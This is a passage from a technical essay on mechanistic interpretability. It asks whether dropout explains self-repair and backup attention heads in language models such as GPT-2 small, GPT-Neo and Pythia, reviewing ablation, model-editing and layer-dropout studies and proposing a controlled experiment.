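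Even the remainder may have little to do with missing components. Rushing and Nanda saw GPT-2 small's backup heads copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. These heads also began to copy names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. So they have a use in the intact model, but in the sentence about Mary and John the name movers copy the name first.

Rushing and Nanda's own tentative explanation is iterative inference, in which each layer corrects whatever error remains in the provisional answer in the residual stream, so a later head does what an earlier one failed to do. They cite a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less as they add more of its own output to its input, as if that output were no longer needed. They call the idea speculative and concede that many heads don't fit it.

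## Is self-repair weaker in small models trained without dropout?

Chinchilla 7B and Pythia self-repair even though they were trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. It could still strengthen self-repair, in which case models trained without dropout should repair less than similar models trained with it. For small models, an informal experiment on GPT-Neo seems to support this, as does the finding that copy suppression, which supplies part of the repair in GPT-2 small, is weaker in Pythia.

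### An experiment on GPT-Neo

GPT-Neo 125M is EleutherAI's model of the same size as GPT-2 small, with twelve layers of twelve heads. Its released configuration sets every dropout rate to zero. In a forum discussion of the GPT-2 small circuit, Aryaman Arora recalled that GPT-Neo had no dropout and said he would expect dropout to be the reason backup heads exist (*All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*). Neel Nanda, whose post had started the discussion, shared the intuition.

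Arthur Conmy, one of Wang's co-authors on the GPT-2 small study, replied to Arora with an experiment to test whether compensation occurs only because of dropout. He gave GPT-Neo sequences of ten random tokens followed by the same ten tokens. In the second half, induction heads can predict the next token. At position 13, for example, the current token is the same as token 3, so they attend to token 4. Conmy found four such heads in layer 6.

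He ablated these heads and measured the loss, which is the model's prediction error.

| Heads ablated | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| 6.0, 6.6 or 6.11 | Falls |
| 6.1 | Rises |
| 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11, with 6.1 already ablated | Rises further |

Three of the heads were therefore harmful while head 6.1 was working and helpful once it was gone. Conmy's impression was that compensation still occurs in models trained without dropout, "just to a lesser extent".

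### What changed when head 6.1 was gone

Heads 6.0, 6.1, 6.6 and 6.11 are in the same layer, so none of them receives another's output. Ablating 6.1 therefore can't have changed the outputs of the other three, only their effect on the rest of the model. Conmy guessed that the model uses those outputs differently when 6.1 is missing.

Later layers might respond to the loss of head 6.1 by drawing more on the other three heads, which would be conditional compensation. But the same results could arise even if later layers don't respond to the loss. Suppose a later layer works best when the four heads together supply a signal of 1.1. Head 6.1 supplies 1.0 and each of the others supplies 0.1, so the signal in the intact model is 1.3, which is slightly too strong.

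| Heads ablated | Total signal | Distance from the best level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| One of the three weaker heads | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| All four | 0 | 1.1 |

If the loss grows with the distance from the best level, this reproduces the direction of every change that Conmy reported. Yet each head writes the same amount throughout and the later layer follows the same rule throughout. This is closer to load sharing, with a small surplus, than to a backup that steps in. (The surplus would have to do its harm inside the model. In the second half of each sequence the next token is certain, so a higher final score for it can only lower the loss.)

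Gong and colleagues tested GPT-2 small by freezing a head at its original output after an ablation. The same test could help to tell these cases apart. In GPT-Neo, with head 6.1 ablated, it would give exactly zero for heads 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11, because the ablation doesn't change their outputs. Applying the test to every later head and MLP layer would show where any compensation takes place.

Their conditional co-ablation score follows the same logic as Conmy's experiment, but it compares only the size of a head's effect with and without the other heads. If removing head 6.1 changed another head's effect on the logits from harmful to equally helpful, that other head would score zero.

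Gong and colleagues applied their method to induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, using it to pick heads to add to an incomplete induction circuit. In all eight models, the heads it picked completed the circuit better than randomly chosen ones. In five of the eight, they also did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads, which were a harder control. So in many models, not just GPT-Neo, the importance of an induction head can depend on which other heads are present. However, these comparisons are between ways of choosing heads within one model, so they don't measure whether one model repairs itself more than another.

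### Less than what?

"To a lesser extent" implies a comparison, presumably with GPT-2 small, which Conmy had studied closely. But he gave no matching measurement for that model in his comment. The best-known figures for GPT-2 small come from a different task (choosing between two names), a different kind of head (name movers) and a different measure (the gap between two logits), so they can't be compared directly with a change in loss on random tokens.

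The result may depend heavily on which kind of head is ablated. If Rushing and Nanda are right that models rarely compensate for the loss of induction heads, an experiment on those heads would find weak self-repair with or without dropout. A fair comparison would run the same random sequences through both models, ablate the strongest induction head in each, and measure recovery as a fraction of that head's original contribution.

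Repeating the name experiment on GPT-Neo would be harder. According to Nanda's post, GPT-Neo solves that task by combining MLP layers, so it may have no close equivalent of the three name movers to remove.

GPT-Neo also has a quirk that could distort the usual measure of self-repair. Arora pointed out that the "logit lens" fails on it. This technique applies the model's final scoring matrix to the residual stream partway through, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. On GPT-2 the predictions are sensible and improve from layer to layer, but on the smaller GPT-Neo models they are very unlikely tokens until the last layer has run. A head's direct effect depends on the same matrix. If GPT-Neo's last layer has to transform what earlier heads wrote before the matrix is applied, those heads could matter a lot and still have small direct effects, so the measured self-repair would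 be small too.

Arora also found that the vectors GPT-Neo assigns to tokens point in nearly the same direction. The average cosine similarity between two of them is 0.96, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.225 in GPT-2 small. Nanda traced this to a large constant that all the vectors share. The average vector has a length of about 11, and a typical token's vector is only slightly longer, at 11.4. Once he subtracted the average, the vectors looked normal. This is probably harmless in itself, but it is another difference between the two models that may have nothing to do with dropout.

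### Heads with other main jobs

Arora had not expected a model without dropout to have backup heads, and he offered two explanations. One was that the backup heads mainly do other things but happen to be useful on the task under study, so they end up replacing the main heads. The other was that a model with many layers may spread its real computations over combinations of heads, so asking what a single head does may not give a clear answer.

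The first explanation fits the GPT-Neo result well. Random tokens are very unlike ordinary text, so a head that does some harm on them is presumably useful on other text. If heads 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11 do other work that involves attending to earlier repetitions, some of their output would also help predict the repeated sequence, but might only be needed when 6.1 is missing. The explanation also fits GPT-2 small, where Rushing and Nanda saw backup name movers copying names in ordinary text with nothing ablated.

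This leaves less for dropout to explain. If heads with other functions can act as backups in GPT-Neo, they can do so in GPT-2 small as well, and dropout would have to explain only the self-repair GPT-2 small has beyond that. Nobody knows how much that is. Ablating the three GPT-Neo heads on ordinary text, one at a time and with head 6.1 intact, would give some idea. If the loss rises clearly, the heads are useful in the intact model, and training on missing parts isn't needed to explain why they exist.

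### Copy suppression in Pythia

In the other comparison, McDougall and colleagues gave attention heads in several model families two scores. One measures how strongly a head suppresses the correct name in sentences about Mary and John. The other measures how strongly it suppresses the correct continuation of a repeated random sequence, the opposite of what an induction head does. Among heads that scored above zero on both, the two scores tended to rise together, which suggests that both behaviours come from a single tendency to suppress copied tokens. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small had the highest score on each.

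They also found copy suppression in Pythia, "though weaker". Since suppressing heads repair damage by suppressing less, Pythia, the model trained without dropout, should show less of this kind of repair.

However, the scores describe what heads do in intact models. McDougall and colleagues did not measure how much Pythia's suppressing heads restore after an ablation. These heads could also score low because Pythia's earlier heads copy names less strongly, which leaves less to suppress.

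Besides having no dropout, Pythia lacks the *tied embeddings* of GPT-2, which uses one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. In GPT-2, the vector that enters the residual stream when the model reads "love" is therefore also the direction that raises the score of "love". If that vector has a length of 3, it gives "love" a score of 3 × 3 = 9 before any layer has run, while a word whose vector is at right angles to it gets 0. The model starts out predicting that every word will be followed by itself, and some later part has to cancel that prediction.

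McDougall and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why suppressing heads form. It can't be the only one, since Pythia has such heads and its embeddings aren't tied. But it might explain why the strongest suppressing heads they found were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's versions of GPT-2, all of which have tied embeddings. They also found that GPT-2 small doesn't benefit from the leftover input vector. When they deleted it from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

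A simple two-unit calculation gives another reason to doubt that dropout explains the gap. It suggests that dropout discourages erasure, in which case Pythia should have more copy suppression than GPT-2, not less. The calculation may not apply to whole heads. But even if dropout did strengthen copy suppression, this would be a different process from the one Wang and colleagues proposed.

### What the records say about dropout

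GPT-2's dropout rate is hard to establish. OpenAI's paper on the first GPT gives a rate of 0.1 for the embeddings, the attention weights and the outputs of each layer. The GPT-2 paper says that the model largely follows its predecessor but gives no rate. Hugging Face's default of 0.1 is consistent with GPT-2 having kept that rate but doesn't prove it. Later writers generally assume that GPT-2 used dropout. Thomas (2026) does so in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*, and quotes the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka as saying that most models after GPT-2 no longer used it.

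The evidence about dropout in the other models varies. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues state that Chinchilla 7B was trained without any form of dropout, and McDougall and colleagues say the same of Pythia. The rates for GPT-Neo and the Stanford models come from the configuration files released with the weights. These files list each model's settings but are not logs of the training runs.

| Model | Dropout rate | Tied embeddings | Attention and MLP in a layer | Normalisation | Training text | Passes over the text |
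|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.1 (inferred) | Yes | In sequence | LayerNorm | WebText | Not published |
| Stanford GPT-2 small | 0.1 (configuration) | Yes | In sequence | LayerNorm | OpenWebText | Many |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0 (configuration) | Yes | In sequence | LayerNorm | The Pile | About one |
| Pythia | 0 (paper) | No | In parallel | LayerNorm | The Pile | About one |
| Chinchilla 7B | 0 (paper) | Unclear | In sequence | RMSNorm | MassiveText | Unclear |
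| Llama-7B | None mentioned | No | In sequence | RMSNorm | Mostly web text | About one for most sources |

OpenWebText is a public imitation of WebText, which OpenAI never released. LayerNorm and RMSNorm are two ways of rescaling the residual stream.

### Which differences could matter

GPT-2 small and Pythia differ in dropout, tied embeddings, the order of attention and MLP, and the training text. Any of these could produce a gap in self-repair, and comparing the two models can't show which one is responsible.

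The order of attention and MLP within a layer affects how many later components can respond when a head is removed. For a head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small, three can respond: the MLP in the same layer, and the attention heads and MLP of the last layer. In Pythia, which runs attention and MLP in parallel, only the two in the last layer can. For a head in the last layer, only that layer's MLP can respond in GPT-2 small, and no component can in Pythia. Pythia might therefore repair less near the output even if EleutherAI had trained it with the same dropout as GPT-2.

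The type of normalisation probably matters least. LayerNorm first subtracts a vector's mean and RMSNorm doesn't, but both divide by a measure of the vector's size. Rushing and Nanda note that repair by rescaling works the same way in both.

The training text could matter more than it seems. Web pages alone may offer a different number of overlapping clues to the next token than a mixture like the Pile, which also includes code and scientific papers. In experiments by Rohweder and colleagues, compensation depended strongly on whether the training data contained such overlap.

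Of the models trained without dropout, GPT-Neo 125M is the closest match to GPT-2 small. Both have tied embeddings, the same order of attention and MLP, and the same number of layers and heads. GPT-Neo could therefore also help explain why copy suppression is weaker in Pythia. If GPT-Neo's suppressing heads were as strong as those of GPT-2 small, the lack of dropout would be unlikely to explain Pythia's weaker heads, and tied embeddings would more likely explain the difference. If they were as weak as Pythia's, tied embeddings alone would not be enough to make the heads strong, and dropout would remain a possible explanation.

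Measuring self-repair in each of the Stanford models would show how much it varies by chance. These are several copies of GPT-2 small that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training text. If self-repair differed as much between two copies as it did between the copies and GPT-Neo, the gap with GPT-Neo would not be evidence about the effect of dropout.

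Even this comparison would not separate the effect of dropout from that of repeated training on the same text, since the two tend to go together. Developers use dropout to prevent overfitting, which is mainly a danger when a model sees the same text many times. According to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), large language models are generally trained without dropout because a single pass over the data causes so little overfitting. The Stanford models were trained with dropout and saw their text many times, while GPT-Neo, Pythia and Llama saw most of theirs about once. Repeated training might affect self-repair by itself, for instance by making a model overconfident on familiar text and so giving suppressing heads more overconfidence to reduce. Separating the two effects requires training models on the same text, for the same number of passes, with only the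 dropout rate changed.

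## Models trained alike except for dropout

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning trained language models that differed only in their dropout. They studied how dropout affects performance and did not measure self-repair. But they also tested how easily they could change a fact that a model had learned, which bears on whether dropout makes a model store the same information in several places.

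### Performance after a single pass

The models were BERT-base, which fills in blanked-out words using the text on both sides, and two Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The dropout rate was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and each model went through its training text once. Some runs used "early dropout", which applies dropout for the first 35% of training and then switches it off.

They then compared the models on language modelling and three standard tests. BLiMP tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. In SQuAD the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, and in MNLI it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained without dropout performed better on all four tasks. Early dropout also did worse than no dropout.

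The likely reason is that a single pass leaves dropout little overfitting to prevent. If every batch of text is new, learning the accidental details of one batch doesn't lower the error on the next, so the training error is already a fair estimate of the error on unseen text. Dropout still has its costs, because it adds noise to every update and trains the model with some of its activations missing. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already suggested, for cases where data are scarce, a dropout rate that starts at zero on the first pass and rises as the model repeats the data. (The argument may not extend to skipping whole layers, which *Don't Drop Dropout* recommends for large models.)

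### Two ways to edit a model

Model editing is meant to change one fact in a trained model without affecting anything else, for example changing Honus Wagner's sport from baseball to tennis. Liu and colleagues tried two editing methods on BERT models trained with a dropout rate of either 0 or 0.1.

The first method, MEND, changes the model's weights. The obvious way to do this is to show the model the new answer and take an ordinary training step, but that often spoils unrelated answers or works only for one exact wording. MEND starts from the same gradient, the direction in which a training step would move the weights, and uses small auxiliary networks to improve it. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix W is the product of two vectors:

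gradient = δuᵀ

Here u is the input to the matrix, and δ measures how the error would change with each of its outputs. The auxiliary networks turn these into adjusted vectors ũ and δ̃, and the edit is

new W = W − αδ̃ũᵀ

where α sets the size of the step. This keeps the problem manageable: one MLP matrix in BERT-base has about 2.4 million weights, but its u and δ together have only 3,840 numbers. The auxiliary networks learn from many example edits to make changes that also hold for reworded prompts and leave other answers alone. MEND usually edits weights in only a few layers.

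ReFT, short for representation fine-tuning, leaves the weights as they are and changes the model's internal vectors while it runs. In its standard form, it replaces a vector h at chosen layers and positions with

h + Rᵀ(Ah + b − Rh)

The matrix R picks out a few directions, Rh gives the vector's current values along them, and Ah + b gives the learned target values. If the current value along one direction is 5 and the target is 2, ReFT adds −3, regardless of which parts of the model contributed to the 5.

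MEND was more successful on the model trained without dropout, while ReFT did equally well on both.

### Copies of a fact, or backups?

Liu and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that dropout spreads a fact over several places in the network. On this reading, a weight edit changes some of those places while the others still produce the old answer. ReFT is affected less because it can overwrite the combined output of several parts.

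This describes load sharing, which dropout also favoured in the two-unit calculation. But a backup could also stop an edit from working. Suppose "baseball" starts with a lead of 6 over "tennis", and an edit makes one part support "tennis" as strongly as it used to support "baseball".

| Arrangement before the edit | Support for "tennis" afterwards | Support for "baseball" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
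| One part writes 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Three parts write 2 each | 2 | 4 |
| One part writes 6, and a later part adds whatever is missing | 6 | 6 |

The edit works in the first arrangement and fails in the other two. Telling those two apart requires checking whether the unedited parts changed their output. Under load sharing, each still writes 2, whereas the backup's output rises from 0 to 6. Liu and colleagues did not check this or use causal probes to find where either model stored its facts, so their results do not test conditional compensation.

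Even the evidence for load sharing is indirect. The model trained without dropout was also the better language model, and better models may be easier to edit. Alternatively, dropout may steer training towards weights whose exact values matter less, because it makes the updates noisier. A weight edit of a given size would then change the output less, even if each fact were stored in one place. Researchers have also mostly studied self-repair in models unlike BERT. BERT rescales the residual stream after every addition, so the parts' contributions don't simply add up at the end, and the usual measure of direct effect doesn't fully apply.

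### Dropout and superposition

If dropout encourages a model to store copies of features, a layer of fixed size should have room for fewer different ones. Some evidence for this concerns superposition, in which a layer fits in extra features by giving them overlapping directions. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent, because overlapping features then seldom interfere with each other.

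Edoardo Pona (2023) tested the effect of dropout on this in *Superposition and Dropout*, a write-up of a hackathon project. He trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into a narrower hidden layer h and then reconstruct them:

h = dropout(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The features were artificial, so he could control how sparse they were and how much each one counted towards the error.

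With five features and two hidden neurons, a network trained without dropout stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When the features were very sparse, it stored all five, with directions that formed a regular pentagon. A network trained with dropout never stored all five. At most, it placed features in opposite pairs along the two neurons' axes, which leaves room for four. Networks with 20 features and five neurons also showed less superposition under dropout, at least when the features were sparse.

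Pona used a high drop rate of 0.4, and the networks reconstructed their inputs less well than those without dropout. At a rate of 0.15, both reconstruction quality and the amount of superposition were intermediate. To check whether dropout had merely slowed learning, he trained a network without dropout and stopped once it performed as well as the dropout networks. It still had much more superposition than they did.

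Dropout slightly increased superposition in one case, when the features differed in importance and were rarely absent, because the network stored weak versions of less important features that it would otherwise have ignored. When all features were equally important, dropout only reduced superposition.

Pona's tentative explanation is that when a feature is spread over n neurons, the probability that dropout removes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.4, that is 60% for one neuron and 36% for two. Spreading a quantity over two units made the error smaller in the earlier calculation, but those units had nothing else to store. Suppose instead that two neurons hold one feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) and another in the direction (0.71, −0.71). When only the first feature is present, the network reads the second as 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If dropout removes the second neuron, the network reads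 0.5 for a feature that isn't there. Dropout therefore gives a reason to spread features out if there are neurons to spare, and otherwise to keep them on separate neurons.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, developed a measure that also works where nobody knows the true features. They train an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a layer's activity down into features, and calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total. The effective number of features is then

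F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four features have equal shares of the activity, F = 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In toy models, where the true degree of superposition is known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94.

Dropout systematically lowered this measure, and Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout limits the network's capacity. They contrast this with earlier work in which noise such as dropout led networks to encode features redundantly, so that single neurons served several features. The two findings are compatible, because a layer that keeps two copies of each feature can have neurons that each serve more features and still represent fewer features in total.

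That would also loosely fit the editing results. Less overlap between features should by itself make a model easier to edit without side effects, but the BERT model trained with dropout was harder to edit. Extra copies of features could explain this. In Pona's smallest networks, however, dropout reduced the number of neurons per feature instead of adding copies.

None of this tests self-repair, because Pona's networks have a single hidden layer, so no later unit can respond when an earlier one fails. A reader of his post predicted that in a transformer, dropout would reduce superposition within a layer and add redundancy between layers. Pona replied that he hadn't explored that case and expected the effect to be more complex. McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as a possible cause of self-repair. If it is one, dropout might weaken self-repair by reducing superposition.

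### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured self-repair in models that differ only in their dropout. Rohweder and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the Hydra effect had not yet been explored in terms of training dynamics and data. The experiment would not be especially difficult, and the earlier results suggest how to design it.

GPT-2 small would be a good architecture, since researchers know its backup heads well and its attention heads have an MLP after them even in the last layer. Attention dropout and residual dropout should vary separately, because only attention dropout can remove most of a head's output. Six settings could cover this: attention dropout alone at 0.1 and 0.3, residual dropout alone at 0.1 and 0.3, neither, and both at 0.1. Embedding dropout would be off in all six. All models should train on the same text for one pass.

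Each setting needs several random seeds. With five seeds per setting (thirty training runs in all), two settings would have to differ by about 1.5 times the usual spread between seeds before one could be fairly confident the difference wasn't chance. Using the same five seeds in every setting might make smaller differences visible.

The measurement could follow Rushing and Nanda, using the tokens on which each head's direct effect is largest, but with the final normalisation held at its original scale. Dividing the total repair over all those tokens by the total direct effect lost would be better than averaging the percentages for single tokens. Head 9.9 in one model doesn't correspond to head 9.9 in another, so the comparison has to be between whole layers of heads.

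With the normalisation frozen, self-repair is exactly the sum of the changes in what later parts contribute to the correct token's logit. One can split each change at zero:

takeover = max(after, 0) − max(before, 0)

weaker erasure = min(after, 0) − min(before, 0)

A neuron whose contribution to the answer goes from −0.3 to +0.2 after an ablation scores 0.2 for takeover and 0.3 for weaker erasure. A part that supports the answer less after the ablation has a negative takeover score, because it depended on the ablated head. The split should apply to single heads and neurons, since supporting parts can offset erasers in a whole layer's total.

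The split has a weakness, because a single steady response can cross zero and be counted in both categories. For example, one neuron that Ahmad and colleagues studied in Llama contributed 0.10 against the verdict in the intact model and 0.25 in favor of it once they had pushed the main signal far enough the other way. Weakening each head in steps, as well as removing it, would show whether dropout produces units that switch on or only makes gradual responses steeper.

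Load sharing needs its own score, taken before any ablation. If the heads that support the correct token contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, the effective number of heads is

(c₁ + c₂ + …)² / (c₁² + c₂² + …)

Two equal heads give 2, and a single head gives 1. This measure also counts heads that raise the same token for unrelated reasons, so it would help to compare the damage from removing all the heads together with the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. The two are equal if the heads merely share the work, but removing them together does more damage if some are backups for others. Gong and colleagues found that removing GPT-2 small's name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

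Two more controls seem necessary. Dropout will probably make the models somewhat worse at prediction, so the experiment should also compare each model trained with dropout to an earlier checkpoint of a dropout-free model with the same error, much as Pona did with his toy networks. It should also use both zero ablation and resample ablation, in case backups that learned from dropout respond only to missing outputs.

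### What each outcome would mean

| Change as dropout increases | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Takeover rises with attention dropout but hardly with residual dropout | Models learn to replace heads that go missing, as Wang and colleagues supposed |
| Takeover rises equally with both | Dropout strengthens backups, but probably through noise in general |
| Load sharing rises and takeover stays the same | Dropout makes models more robust without making them repair more |
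| Takeover rises and weaker erasure falls by as much | Dropout changes the kind of self-repair but not the amount |
| No difference larger than the spread between seeds | Any effect of dropout at these rates is too small for the experiment to detect |

If Liu and colleagues interpret the editing results correctly, we would expect the third outcome. Takeover could also fall if load sharing displaces backups.

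The Chinchilla experiment did not rule out the claim that erasure needs no dropout but true backups do. That claim would be false if single heads clearly took over for one another in models trained without dropout. If no head took over for another even at a dropout rate of 0.3, dropout would not be sufficient to cause takeover.

Using dropout for only the first 35% of training would provide a further test. In the two-unit calculation, a backup that acts only when another unit is missing neither helps nor harms the model without dropout, so removing it would not lower the loss. Backups that formed early might therefore survive to the end of training. If they faded after dropout stopped, this would suggest that they need constant training pressure to persist or that they impair the model in normal use.

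### Whether existing models are enough

Liu and colleagues say they have released their code and models. A first test on the two Pythia sizes would take little compute because it needs no new training. If each setting has only one seed, though, a difference between dropout rates could be due to chance. If each model uses a single rate for every kind of dropout, comparing checkpoints also won't show whether attention dropout or residual dropout is responsible. Thomas has also published a GPT-2-style model that he retrained without dropout. It might form another pair with his original version, but a difference between those two could also be due to chance.

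EleutherAI has released copies of Pythia 160M that differ from the original only in the seed for their starting weights, as part of a collection of fifty training runs. These copies can't show what dropout does, but testing them would show how much self-repair varies by chance at that size, and so whether five seeds per setting would be enough.

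## Networks trained with heads or layers removed at random

Ordinary dropout almost never removes a whole attention head, so it does little to prepare a model for losing one in a self-repair experiment. Several research groups have dropped whole units, heads or layers during training and then removed parts of the same kind from the finished network. If dropout can be enough to make a network withstand the removal of a part, these networks should withstand it. However, most of these studies measured only how well the network still performed, not whether the remaining parts compensated for the missing one.

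### Single units in image networks

Classic dropout removes single units, so the matching test is to ablate single units. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ran this test on small networks that classify MNIST digits. They trained some networks on the correct labels and others on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising the images. The dropout rates were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. After training, they set a growing number of randomly chosen units to zero and tracked accuracy on the training images.

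All the networks lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the drop rate used in training. Beyond that, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon began to fail, while those trained on correct labels kept much more of their accuracy.

Networks trained on correct labels were robust beyond the dropout rate used in training, but dropout was probably not the reason, because they were about equally robust at all three rates. The comparison didn't include a rate of zero, but in a separate experiment without dropout, networks trained on correct labels again withstood ablation better than networks trained on shuffled ones. Learning a real pattern seems to leave a network less dependent on any particular unit than memorising does.

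Morcos and colleagues had predicted that the memorising networks would fail. A network can protect a memorised label by storing it in several units, but training encourages only enough copies to withstand the dropout rate used. If a label has three copies, dropout at a rate of 0.1 removes all of them one time in a thousand, while ablating half of the units at random removes all of them one time in eight.

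Copies of this kind are a form of load sharing, so accuracy can stay the same after ablation without any repair. Suppose three units each add 2 to the correct digit's lead over the next most likely digit. Ablating two of them cuts the lead from 6 to 2, and the network still gives the right answer.

Other experiments by Morcos and colleagues show that factors besides dropout can make a network robust to ablation. Image networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity across a batch of examples, were consistently more robust than networks trained without it. Among 200 networks that differed only in random seed, data order and learning rate, those that did best on new images also tended to withstand ablation best. A training method that improves performance on new images might therefore make a network more robust as well.

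### Whole attention heads

*Scheduled DropHead* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) applied dropout to whole attention heads. Its main test was English-to-German translation, using an encoder-decoder transformer with 16 heads in each attention layer. During training, DropHead removed each head with probability 0.2 and scaled up the output of the rest. In the scheduled version, the rate began high, fell to zero early in training and then climbed again.

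The comparison model already used ordinary dropout in its feed-forward (MLP) layers, normally at a rate of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues lowered this rate to 0.2 when they added DropHead, so the experiment compares ordinary dropout with a combination of DropHead and weaker ordinary dropout.

Zhou and colleagues measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. The intact models scored 28.7 with normal training, 29.2 with DropHead and 29.4 with the scheduled version. They then removed the most important head in each layer, one layer at a time, and averaged the change in BLEU.

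| Where the removed head was | Normal training | DropHead | Scheduled DropHead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, reading the English | −0.47 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| Decoder, reading the English | −1.05 | −0.79 | −0.70 |
| Decoder, reading the German so far | −0.32 | −0.27 | −0.25 |

Scheduled DropHead cut the damage from losing a head by a third for the heads that matter most, those through which the decoder attends to the English sentence. After losing one of these heads, a model trained this way scored about 28.7 on average, the same as the normal model with every head in place, while the normal model fell to about 27.65. Zhou and colleagues also found that models trained with DropHead kept their quality better as they lost more heads.

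This is good evidence that dropping heads in training makes a model less vulnerable to losing them. But the BLEU scores don't show whether computation is spread more evenly across the heads or later parts of the model compensate more when a head is missing.

Zhou and colleagues favour load sharing as the explanation. They set out to stop a few heads from dominating each layer, and they take the smaller damage as a sign that more heads do useful work. They also trained a model with ordinary attention dropout, which is the kind of dropout in GPT-2 that comes closest to removing a head. It scored 28.7, the same as the normal model, but they don't report how it scored after losing its most important heads, which would have helped test whether attention dropout prepares a model for such losses.

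More direct evidence of sharing comes from speech recognition. In *Stochastic Attention Head Removal*, Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to transcribe speech while removing each head with a probability of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. They also used ordinary dropout at 0.1. On recorded telephone conversations, their best setting cut the share of wrong words from about 9.0% to 8.7%. They kept all heads in place when testing, so there is no score with heads removed to compare.

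They did, however, find that random removal made the attention patterns of heads in the same layer more alike. Since these heads don't receive one another's output, the greater similarity suggests that they share work rather than take over only when another head is removed. It isn't proof, since two heads can attend to the same moment of speech and extract different information from it.

### Whole layers

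Dropping layers is a harsher form of training, and it has produced some of the largest gains in robustness. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) dropped each layer with probability 0.2, a method they called LayerDrop. One of their models was a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They measured its perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

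The intact model had a perplexity of 18.3 on the test text, compared with 18.7 for the same design trained normally. Fan and colleagues then removed every other layer, leaving eight. Without further training, the shortened model had a perplexity of 20.78 on a separate validation text, and additional training lowered this only to 20.56. They say the normally trained model performed poorly when it lost layers, but they show its scores only on a plot.

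A drop rate of 0.2 removes about three of the 16 layers on average, and eight or more in about 0.7% of cases. The model therefore still worked with far more layers missing than was usual in training, unlike the image networks that had memorised shuffled labels. Fan and colleagues remark on this, but they also found that higher drop rates worked better if they planned to remove many layers. Removing the first or last half of the model did much more harm than removing every other layer.

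Later layers in the shortened model could have compensated for the missing ones, but load sharing, helped by normalisation, might also produce a good score. In an extreme case, each of the 16 layers adds 1 to the correct token's score and all write in the same direction. Removing eight layers halves both the total and the length of the residual stream, so the final normalisation restores the full score even though no layer has changed its output.

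In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) at Meta later used layer dropout to let a model produce tokens without running all its layers. The first layers draft several tokens quickly, and the remaining layers check them. To make the drafts usable, they continued training Llama 2 with a drop rate that rose from zero in the first layer to 0.1 in the last, which removed about 1.4 of the 7-billion-parameter model's 32 layers on average. They compared the result with the original Llama 2, running both models with all their layers and then with only the first half.

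| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia, 32 layers | Perplexity, first 16 layers | TriviaQA score, 32 layers | TriviaQA score, first 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 7B | 4.32 | 1,900 | 58.5% | 0.6% |
| After LayerSkip training | 4.30 | 8.12 | 56.8% | 11.8% |

TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions. The improvement in perplexity is very large, but dropout accounts for at most part of it, because LayerSkip also adds an *early exit loss*, which trains the model to predict the next token directly from the output of earlier layers. Elhoushi and colleagues tested the two separately in a smaller experiment. The middle layer's perplexity normally rose sharply during training. The early exit loss prevented this, while layer dropout alone only reduced the rise.

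LayerSkip also gives the clearest example of robustness without self-repair. When the model stops after layer 16, no later head or neuron is left to compensate. The first 16 layers run exactly as they do in the full model, so their better predictions must come from work they now do in every run.

### Layer dropout in 2026

The studies of dropped heads and layers up to 2020 used small models, mostly trained with many passes over limited data. *Don't Drop Dropout*, which shares its lead author with LayerSkip, tested layer dropout in 2026 under more current conditions. It included more than 2,400 training runs, with models of up to 8.2 billion parameters and up to 160 billion tokens of text. The aim was to save computation, since a skipped layer requires none.

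A model's average drop rate in training predicted how well it coped, without retraining, with skipped layers or an early exit. This is strong evidence that structured dropout increases robustness, because the experiment varied the amount of dropout under controlled conditions instead of comparing unrelated models. Nobody has yet measured a similar dose-response relationship between ordinary dropout and self-repair.

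The recommended recipe uses higher drop rates in later layers and lowers the rates as training proceeds. If models trained this way can still work without a layer at the end of training, they don't need constant drop rates to keep that ability.

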